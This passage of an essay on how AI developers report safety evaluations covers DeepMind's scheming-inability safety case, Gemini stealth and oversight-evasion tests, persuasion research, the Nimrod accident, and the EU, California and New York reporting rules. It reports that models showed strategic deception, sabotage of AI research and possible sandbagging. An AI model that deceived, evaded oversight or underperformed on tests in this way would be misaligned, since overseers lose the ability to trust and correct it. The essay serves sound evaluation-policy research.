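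The safety case has merit as research because it states a clear claim and shows how each piece of evidence is supposed to support it, which few system cards do. DeepMind also released the tests for others to use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits DeepMind for this and for the detail it provides, while noting that the tests cover the model's capabilities but not its tendencies.

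DeepMind was also unusually open about weaknesses in its case. The reviewers list 20 defeaters and note that DeepMind had already raised ten of them. They object that DeepMind neither resolved these ten nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers were able to find the other ten because the case was open.

### The same claim in Google's later reports

Google repeated the argument for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, saying that severe harm through the main misalignment threats requires basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth, and that the model had too little of either. According to the summary, the model solved one of four stealth tests, although the report elsewhere refers to five.

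Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the 2.5 models on most of the stealth tests, and much worse on the one about patterns in oversight. Google does not explain the drop. The newer model may have a different weakness, but when a generally more capable model gets worse at evading oversight, the result should also prompt a check for sandbagging.

Google called its approach exploratory and again attached no criteria for accepting risk. But it relied on the argument to answer outside testers, who had found that Gemini 3 Pro has "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google replied that severe real-world harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. That reply depended on the test results, since Google couldn't have made it if the model had passed the tests. It also depended on the inference from test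 results to real use, for which the reviewers later found only weak support.

Google did have some separate evidence from outside testers, who found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models but didn't consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps. The testers thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way on its own.

In April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google set a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches this level if it has enough of both abilities that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. For stealth, the model must be able to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds easier than matching the most skilled humans.

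If a model is above that level, Google will regularly assess the remaining risk, considering how the model tends to behave and how good the defences are. These assessments cover high-risk uses inside the company, such as building security systems or automating AI research, so Google is now clearer about what internal deployment involves. If a model is below that level and reaches none of the other danger levels, Google treats the risk as acceptable. An inability argument that began as an illustration can now help clear a model for release, so the weak link between test results and real use matters more than it did in 2025.

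Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon covers much more than these tests. It assesses the model against the tracked level in about four pages, then separately assesses the overall risk of losing control in about eleven, including three on key assumptions. An alignment assessment covers cheating and overreach, and other sections cover monitoring and whether the model recognised or deliberately failed tests of its weapons knowledge. This is closer to the mix of evidence that the reviewers wanted. Monitoring of real work may be the most useful addition, because there is no test for the model to recognise.

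## How unrelated results and long documents affect readers

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers more kinds of evidence than the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case did. Broader evidence makes a document longer, and so do results unrelated to safety. An unrelated result should not change a reader's confidence according to the likelihood-ratio calculation, but psychologists have found that extra material can raise or lower people's confidence, depending on how they read.

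### When more arguments persuade

In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo compared messages containing three arguments with messages containing nine. *Access to Attitude Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) reports that people who seemed to be judging by rules of thumb agreed more with the longer messages. They probably used the rule that length implies strength. This shortcut is reasonable if strong messages usually contain more detail, and it saves effort because people often have to read carefully to tell good arguments from bad ones.

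People also find varied evidence more persuasive. Those who learn that cows and badgers share some property are more willing to believe that all mammals have it than those who learn the same about cows and horses. This instinct resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to look for evidence of a different kind, but it is sound only when all the evidence bears on the same conclusion. A system card with results on hacking, social bias and the model's own welfare is varied because it covers several subjects, and a hurried reader could mistake this for varied support for a single claim.

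### When extra items weaken a judgement

Other experiments found the opposite. In 1981, Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Robert Lemley described a "dilution effect", in which irrelevant details make people's judgements less extreme.

An earlier experiment by James Shanteau shows the effect clearly because the right answer is easy to calculate. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one box, putting each bead back, and participants estimated the probability that the box was the mostly white one. Each white bead multiplies the odds that it was by 0.7/0.3, and each red bead divides them by the same amount, so drawing one of each leaves the odds unchanged.

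| Beads drawn so far | Correct probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84% | 69% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84% | 64% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84% | 61% |

The participants were too cautious to begin with, and evidence that cancelled itself out made them more so.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the dilution effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to everyday conversation, in which people assume that whatever they are told is relevant and so try to use it. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue instead that irrelevant details change how well a person seems to fit a category. Details that seem out of place weaken the judgement, while typical ones can strengthen it. If this applies to system cards, a result that looks like ordinary safety work could raise confidence in a claim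 even though it has no bearing on it. However, psychologists in Taiwan later found that typical details also caused dilution, so the reversal may not be reliable.

Dilution doesn't always make judgements worse, either. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, Sanborn and colleagues (2015) found that people overrated strong evidence when they saw it alone, but accurately judged a mixture of strong and irrelevant evidence. The irrelevant item therefore corrected an error instead of increasing it, as it had in the bead experiment.

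### Why presenters add too much

In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) studied the effect of adding an item that is only mildly good. They asked 12 people to imagine selling an iPod with a cover and to choose whether to add one free music download, and 11 added it. Another 42 people each saw one of the two packages and said how much they would pay. The average was $242 without the download and $177 with it.

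The sellers added up the value of the items, while the buyers judged them by something closer to their average value, which a minor item lowers. Weaver and colleagues found the same pattern in seven studies, including one on hotel advertising. In the last study, sellers predicted buyers' reactions better after a prompt to consider the "big picture". The $65 gap is uncertain because the sample was small and individual offers varied widely.

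The effect extends beyond products. In *Top 10 Reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) examined lists that government agencies and charities had written to persuade people to stop smoking, vote or exercise. These lists mixed moderately good reasons with very good ones, and they persuaded people less than shorter lists of only the best reasons.

In 1998, Christopher Hsee found an effect closely related to the paradox, in which people who see only one option sometimes value it more when it contains less. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, a 2025 talk at the psychology conference SIPS, reported a replication of three of his studies with 403 people. The effect appeared in all three, with sizes of 0.99 standard deviations (originally 0.70), 0.32 (originally 0.74) and 0.76 (originally 0.97).

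Hsee's work suggests another explanation for the paradox. The iPod sellers compared two packages and could see what the larger one added, while each buyer saw only one package and had nothing to compare it with. The difference may therefore come from making a comparison and have little to do with selling or buying. If so, a government official who compares two developers' system cards might prefer the longer one, even if its extra pages would not have helped it when read alone.

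### What might apply to system cards

The people in these experiments judged beads, music players and lists of reasons to stop smoking. A biosecurity specialist reading a system card knows far more about the subject and has more reason to be careful, so the sizes of these effects are of little use for predicting how such a reader will respond. The conditions under which the effects occur are more useful.

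The sheer number of results sways readers only when they aren't paying attention, which is likely in a 200-page document. Even an expert may study one chapter closely and skim the rest. A virologist, for example, could judge the virology results on their merits but still be impressed by the number of cyber tests.

Careful reading is a weaker defence against dilution. Psychologists who study accountability have argued that pressure to think in a complex way can increase the effect, because it encourages people to combine information from many sources, including irrelevant ones. The Taiwanese researchers tried five ways of directing people's thinking, and only asking participants to consider the opposite removed the dilution. Telling them that they would have to explain their judgement didn't remove it, and neither did asking them to be unbiased. Assessors who use Good's weight of evidence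 have to do something similar to considering the opposite, because they have to imagine that the safety claim is false.

Irrelevant information can dilute bad news as well as good news. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, participants read something clearly good or clearly bad about a product, and irrelevant information reduced the difference between their verdicts. A developer would therefore be unwise to surround one strong reassuring result with forty pages of general benchmarks, because they could make a safe model look less safe. If the result were alarming, the developer might benefit from adding those pages, since they could make a dangerous model look less dangerous.

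*When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) found that mentioning a minor flaw after a product's good points can make people like the product more if they are reading with little effort. A system card that mentions a slight regression near the end of a favourable summary could benefit in the same way. Developers should still report regressions, but one minor admission isn't evidence that they have disclosed the major problems.

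### The Nimrod safety case

Safety engineers have an example of a long document that wrongly reassured people. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the immediate cause was fuel touching something very hot in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and that the crew couldn't reach.

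The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod about eighteen months earlier, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). It took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers, he says, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It was also unfinished, with 40% of the hazards still "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

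Haddon-Cave traced the failure to the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. But the flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that three design flaws, dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989, contributed crucially to the accident. The aircraft had flown with all three for only about half of those 30 years, and earlier incidents should have served as a warning. AI developers take a similar risk when they argue that a new model resembles one they have already judged acceptable.

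In his 2017 lecture, Haddon-Cave called the result a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He listed length as one of several problems, along with obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. A shorter Nimrod safety case written under the same assumption would probably have missed the same dangers.

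He proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" and having organisations write them in-house, keeping them succinct, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". In a December 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*, he said the Ministry of Defence had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Military and nuclear regulators now include the Nimrod's failings in their guidance.

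According to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, safety cases for offshore installations now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are supposed to protect will ever read one. The extra pages can neither raise nor lower the confidence of workers who don't read them.

### Irrelevant evidence in real safety arguments

The Nimrod safety case left things out, while other safety cases include evidence that doesn't support the claim beside it. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), two reviewers searched three published safety cases for faulty reasoning. One was for a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe. In the nine pages they examined, the reviewers found 29 fallacies, 20 of them failures of relevance.

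Those 20 came in three forms. In their later list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers, the researchers added the "verbose argument", in which irrelevant material could distract a reader from a weakly supported claim. The first example below comes from the air traffic case, and the other three are invented.

| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | The evidence doesn't bear on the claim | To show that the design of flight-crew training is valid, the authors say that they have specified various parts of the programme |
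| Drawing the wrong conclusion | The evidence supports some other claim | A developer shows that its model refuses dangerous requests, and concludes that the model lacks dangerous knowledge |
| Red herring | A side issue replaces the question | In a section on whether thieves could copy the model's weights, a developer describes how useful doctors find the model |
| Verbose argument | Bulk hides a weak point | A developer puts one untested paragraph about monitoring among forty pages of coding scores |

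The flight-crew example included four reasons for the claim, but only one concerned whether the training design was valid. A reader who counted the reasons would have thought the claim four times better supported than it was.

The figure 20 out of 29 exaggerates how varied the problem was. Fifteen of the 16 "wrong reasons" came from a single repeated inference. If that inference counts once, relevance accounts for 6 of 15 fallacies. The two reviewers also marked mostly different fallacies, with 15 marked by one, 18 by the other, and only four by both.

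Length was a poor guide to quality in this small sample. The reviewers found 14 fallacies in two pages of a second air traffic case. The third case was a 22-page argument that a Swiss clay formation could safely hold radioactive waste for ten million years. The reviewers found only two fallacies in it, and both considered it the most convincing. It used the space to give several arguments for the same conclusion. The comparison is rough because the reviewers read mainly diagrams in the air traffic cases and prose in the Swiss one.

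Greenwell and colleagues assumed that nobody writing a safety case intends to deceive, and excluded deliberately misleading tactics from their catalogue. An honest author can still write a diversionary argument by including everything that seems favourable, as Weaver's iPod sellers did.

### Whether safety cases invite confirmation

If the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case went wrong by assuming safety, asking AI developers to argue for safety might encourage the same mistake. Ryan Greenblatt makes this objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He expects writing a safety case to have "bad epistemic effects", meaning that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will become worse at judging whether it is. He thinks the pressure to argue for safety is greater because a company that couldn't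 make a good case would very likely carry on anyway and would want its case to look as good as possible.

Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports. Each company would set out the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, failures to follow its own policies, interviews with staff, and risks it lacks the evidence to rule out. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report and check what the company had removed before publication. The report wouldn't have to include a conclusion about the level of risk.

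Greenblatt also answers the main objection to his proposal, that it takes the burden of proof off developers. When evidence is scarce, "the company can't show that its model is safe" sounds like a reason to stop, while "nobody has found compelling evidence of danger" sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs with developers, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that pointing out their flaws would make anyone act. He would accept a safety case inside a risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

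A commenter on his post doubts that the name matters much, since a company unwilling to write about extreme dangers in a safety case would be no more willing to do so in a risk report. Anthropic's first risk report gives this some support. It is 104 pages long, but *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed commentary, finds some risks conspicuously missing. The commentary proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered", where Anthropic would explain each omission, sometimes in only a sentence or two.

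Feakins and colleagues, writing from a safety engineering perspective, reply that Greenblatt describes what happens when people write safety cases badly, which engineers have long called paper safety. A proper safety case rests on risk management that starts before anyone builds the system. The developer identifies hazards, removes those it can, reduces the others, records what remains, and names someone responsible for accepting it, so making a safety case includes gathering evidence of danger.

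Feakins and colleagues think that much of the research on AI safety cases no longer considers a system's whole life. Researchers such as Clymer and Buhl justify safety cases by their record in other industries, but that record comes from safety cases that do. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release, so the argument tends to be that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

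For the same reason, Feakins and colleagues reject the idea, which they attribute to Bowen and colleagues, that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling safety case. Military engineers keep reassessing a system until it leaves service. Feakins and colleagues also object to limiting safety cases to catastrophes. They question whether a model learning the wrong goal is a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage.

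One example starts with a model's knowledge of weapons. The training data is too large to filter out all the dangerous material, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. It then adds another method because this training is imperfect, and decides whether to accept the side effects, such as a greater tendency to flatter users. A reader can see what the developer tried and why, but the example includes no estimate of how much weapons risk remains.

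Greenblatt and his critics are partly talking about different things. Feakins and colleagues describe good practice, whereas he predicts what companies will do under commercial pressure. The Nimrod safety case gives each side some support. The people who prepared it listed hazards and recorded their status, and they could have drawn on decades of experience with safety cases in other British industries, but they still produced a document that mainly confirmed what they already believed. However, Haddon-Cave also concluded that the aircraft, XV230, would not have been lost if they had prepared the case with proper skill and care.

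The two sides also disagree about how to include the argument against safety. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. The Taiwanese dilution experiment still offers some support for the suggestion, since the instruction to consider the opposite was the only one that worked.

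Whichever document it chooses, a developer can't produce all the evidence in the weeks before a launch. It can still run more tests then, but it's too late to consider the dangers before choosing the training data.

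## What laws and reporting standards require

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have already settled part of the disagreement between Greenblatt and his critics about what kind of document a developer should write. Some of their rules require a developer to publish or hand over information, such as test results, while others require it to explain why that information shows that the risk is acceptable. As of December 2026, the EU's rules require this explanation most clearly, but even they don't require the developer to publish it in full.

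### The EU's model report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, released on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary; companies may show compliance by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

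Under the Code, a company writes a model report before releasing a model and gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Measure 7.2 requires a "detailed justification" of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead.

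To meet this measure, the developer of the invented model from earlier sections would have to do more than report a low score on its practical test. It would also have to explain why a model with that score can't help a novice past the usual obstacles, and how much margin it allowed for users who get more out of the model than the testers did.

Measure 7.3 requires the company to report all evaluation results that are "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so general benchmark results belong in the report only if they bear on such a risk. For each evaluation, the company must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, compare the scores with human ones where that makes sense, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A company that relies on a new model being "similarly safe or safer" than an older one must justify both the comparison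 and its choice of reference model.

The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. A change like Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology safeguards two months after launch raises the question of whether this has happened. For its most capable models, a company generally has to send an update at least every six months.

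The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, companies must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards, but the measure doesn't mention the justification.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

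*California SB 53* (2025), available in full from AGORA, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish "summaries" of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can include this information in a system card. The law does not require developers to explain why the results support their conclusion, though it does require them to justify redactions and material changes to the framework.

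| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All that are relevant to systemic risk, with methods | Summaries |
| Samples of what the model did | At least five per relevant evaluation | Not required |
| Why the risk is acceptable | Detailed justification | Not required |
| What would undermine that conclusion | Foreseeable conditions | Not required |
| Who receives the full version | The AI Office | Nobody outside the company |

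Two other provisions of SB 53 do affect a developer's reasoning. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so if it promises in the framework to publish its reasoning, California can enforce that promise.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. They also exempted risk assessments of models used inside the company from the public disclosure rules. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

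The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law lacks verification. The group also quotes California Governor Gavin Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the largest developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" risk management frameworks, and developers must also file disclosures and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation.

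The amended act closely follows SB 53 in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so it too is mainly a disclosure law. That could change, because the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out.

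Both state laws also face federal opposition. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### What the companies promise

SB 53 makes frameworks binding, so their wording matters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) quotes two promises from that year. OpenAI said it would publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations, "our reasoning for the deployment decision", and any other context that was decisive. Anthropic said it would release "key information" about evaluation and deployment, leaving out sensitive details, which it could do without justifying its decision to deploy.

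Their practice only partly matches this difference. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card leaves out the scores that would have changed its assessment, and Anthropic now publishes some of its arguments in separate risk reports.

Google DeepMind has proposed using safety cases for future systems. It treats the risk from a model as acceptable if the model is below all of the company's danger levels, so justifying such a model mostly means showing that it is below them.

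The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. But it says the frameworks "have weak teeth" and that some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### STREAM, applied to one biology test

The laws contain little guidance on how to report an individual test. STREAM, published in August 2025, provides detailed guidance for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and produced 28 criteria in six groups. They illustrate each criterion with an invented example. The following account treats the examples as if they all described one test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a virology experiment.

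The first group covers the threat. The developer describes the attackers it has in mind as a few people with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 who want to make a dangerous pathogen. It explains that the test is relevant because its expert consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step that takes very specific knowledge. It acknowledges as a limitation that none of the questions involve pathogens that people have used as weapons. It also prints a sample question, with dangerous details blacked out, and says whether the question is typical.

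The developer must also say how strong the evidence from the score is. In the example, the developer told an outside body in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence of the skill and would lead to more testing. If a test is not central to the safety assessment, the developer must say so, which would tell readers that reversing the test's result would not change the safety conclusion.

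The second group covers how the test works, including the number of questions, the answer format and who wrote the answer key. If people graded the answers, the developer reports how closely they agreed. If another model graded them, the developer reports whether anyone checked that model's grades.

The third group covers elicitation. The developer states which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, what tools and prompts the model had, and how much time and how many attempts it was given. The fourth covers performance, including the uncertainty in the scores and the results under other conditions.

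| Conditions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% |
| Better scaffolding | 52.6% |
| Better scaffolding, more resources, best of five answers | 63.7% |

A developer who reported only the standard result could say the model was well under the 60% line, even though it is over that line under the last set of conditions.

The fifth group covers the human comparison. In the example, 15 experts with PhDs had eight hours and could use the internet but not AI assistants. They earned $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and averaged 62%. Pay and time matter because experts who are rushed or don't try will score too low and make the model look more dangerous than it is. (The examples were clearly not written to fit together, since a test on which undergraduates scored 60% and experts 62% would hardly measure expertise.) A developer without a human comparison has to explain why and offer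 another reference point.

The last group covers interpretation. The developer states its conclusion and how much each piece of evidence contributed. In the example, a trial with novices is the primary evidence and a multiple-choice benchmark is only supporting evidence. The developer then says what would have led to a different conclusion. It would have raised the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions had held, among them:

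- The model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks.
- The model's help raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.
- Attackers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.

The developer had sent this list to British and American government institutes before testing. It could still change its mind afterwards, but would have to say so. It also reports that its safety team had two weeks to consider the results and that three of the team's eight core members disagreed with the conclusion. Finally, it states how much it expects performance to improve in the next few months.

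STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could run a poor test and still get full marks by describing it perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. But the criteria on interpretation require more than disclosure, because a developer must give at least a short argument to meet them.

### How three reports from 2025 scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they compared, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. The best-documented evaluation in each report met fewer criteria, even in part: 11 of the 20 that applied for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

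None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation fully, and saying what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

A small omission can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct option per question. It left out results for the harder format that the test's makers recommend, in which the model has to find every correct option. When the makers used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

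For Gemini, Reed and colleagues added the human scores that Google had left out. The model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of the test.

All three graders helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree with some grades. They invited the companies to object before finalising the results. The companies had published all three reports before STREAM existed, so the scores describe what they chose to report unprompted. Anthropic's 2026 cards explain much more of its reasoning on biological weapons, but they would still fall short on the criterion about what would change the conclusion.

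### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two later proposals with similar names cover evaluations of all kinds. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on the problems of evaluation reporting and presents a short summary sheet. The sheet lists the languages and types of input tested, then each benchmark with its score, metric and prompting method. Its main addition is a way to challenge results. The developer would link to a form for disputing a claim, name the team that has to respond, and publish deadlines for that team's decisions.

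The sheet makes gaps easy to see. In the example for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, every entry for safety tests and outside risk assessments is "N.A". The example for OLMo 2, another open model, has a single safety score of 80.6. The sheet makes disclosure tidier, but nothing on it explains what danger that score rules out.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that gathers published results, rather than a form for developers to fill in. It covers about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and shows whether someone could rerun each test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. Researchers can see which settings are missing, while policymakers get a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model.

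They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold about half the time.

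These figures depend on what the system could collect from leaderboards, testing software and contributors, so a setting mentioned only in the text of a system card may count as missing. Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades or pass marks. Their system can give readers reason not to rely on a score, but it doesn't assess whether the score supports a safety claim.

### More results or an argument

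A developer can comply with a disclosure rule by adding results. The developer of the invented model could satisfy SB 53's reporting duty by summarising its practical test, the near-copy, the mathematics score and the biology score, and stating that the model is below its danger threshold. The mathematics score would count as another reported result even though it adds nothing to the safety case. Under a justification rule, however, an extra result helps only if it supports a step in the argument.

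Disclosure rules still have advantages over rules that require justification. Outsiders can supply some of the missing reasoning, as Reed and colleagues did when they added human scores to Gemini's results. An official can also see immediately that a summary is missing, whereas judging an argument about virology takes expertise and often access to the model. And a developer can satisfy a justification rule with a poor argument. The Nimrod safety case was a long justification for an aircraft with fatal design flaws.

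The Code's requirement to list conditions that would break the justification only partly guards against this. A company could list future events, such as the theft of the model's weights, without saying what test score would have been too high. STREAM's criterion is stricter because it concerns the evidence the company had when it made the decision. A regulator would need both disclosures to know whether the tests could have stopped a release.

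### Cost, speed and dangerous details

The first of developers' three main objections to fuller reporting is that it takes too much money and time. Human comparisons are expensive, and in one of STREAM's invented examples, export-control approvals would take 6 to 12 months. STREAM therefore lets developers give a reasoned explanation in place of a human comparison. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, since a developer that has run a careful test already knows most of the details. Reporting separately to several governments also takes work. For models used inside the company, IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a single standard meant to satisfy SB 53, RAISE and the EU Code.

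The second is speed, since companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the Code lets the company deliver its model report up to 15 business days late. The company must still provide an interim report without delay, which has to contain the justification but can leave the detailed test results for later. This order is sensible because a company that can't yet explain why its model is safe enough has no basis for releasing it.

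Published details may help attackers or competitors. A sample question might reveal something about a pathogen, and a full account of elicitation might show people how to draw out more of the model's capabilities. Under STREAM, the developer can remove the sensitive part from the public report and give it confidentially to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen the material.

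The AI Office receives the model report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. It doesn't have to show anyone the original when it publishes, so readers have to trust the developer that the removed information supports the conclusion.

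Confidential disclosure works only if the outside body is independent and says exactly what it checked. The Code allows outside evaluators to keep control over publishing their findings, and SecureBio has published reports on its pre-release assessments independently of the developers. A statement that the elicitation was thorough would make a low score more credible, but readers would still need the developer's argument that a low score means the model is safe to release.

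## How a reviewer can check a collection of results

Readers of a system card usually have to reconstruct the developer's argument before they can judge it. Reviewers in other industries have the same trouble. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument, and some give up and comment mainly on the presentation.

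Tim Kelly, a safety engineer, proposed a four-stage method for reviewing arguments manually in 2007. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that it follows the rules of its notation, checks that it says enough to be assessed, and then looks for weaknesses in it. Most system cards have no written argument to review this way, so a reviewer has to start from the results.

### A procedure in eight steps

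The procedure below combines published methods with some new steps, labelled "synthesis". Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Write out the exact claim, system, use and period. *Source:* *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers obtain all of these from the developer, along with the decision that the case is meant to support. If the developer has left one out, write down the most natural reading and label it a guess.
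2. List every result and use its likelihood ratio to mark it as supporting, opposing or unrelated. Add a fourth mark, context, for a result that helps to interpret others without changing the probability of the claim itself. *Source:* synthesis.
3. Remove each result and ask whether the conclusion still follows. Then put it back, imagine that it had come out the other way, and ask again. *Source:* synthesis. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers for similar information in STREAM.
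4. Check construct validity, elicitation and transfer for the results that matter. *Source:* the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, which depends on all three.
5. Group results that depend on one another, and don't count a group as several independent pieces of evidence. *Source:* Bloomfield and Littlewood's work on arguments with several legs.
6. Look for what is missing. List the ways in which the system could cause harm and compare the list with the developer's, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend. Then compare the card with the previous one to find dropped tests and moved thresholds. *Source:* the second comparison is synthesis.
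7. Search for defeaters and write the best case that the claim is false. *Source:* Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues. Two of their reviewers each took one branch of DeepMind's argument and then criticised each other's work. The team also brainstormed opposing cases and developed the three most promising.
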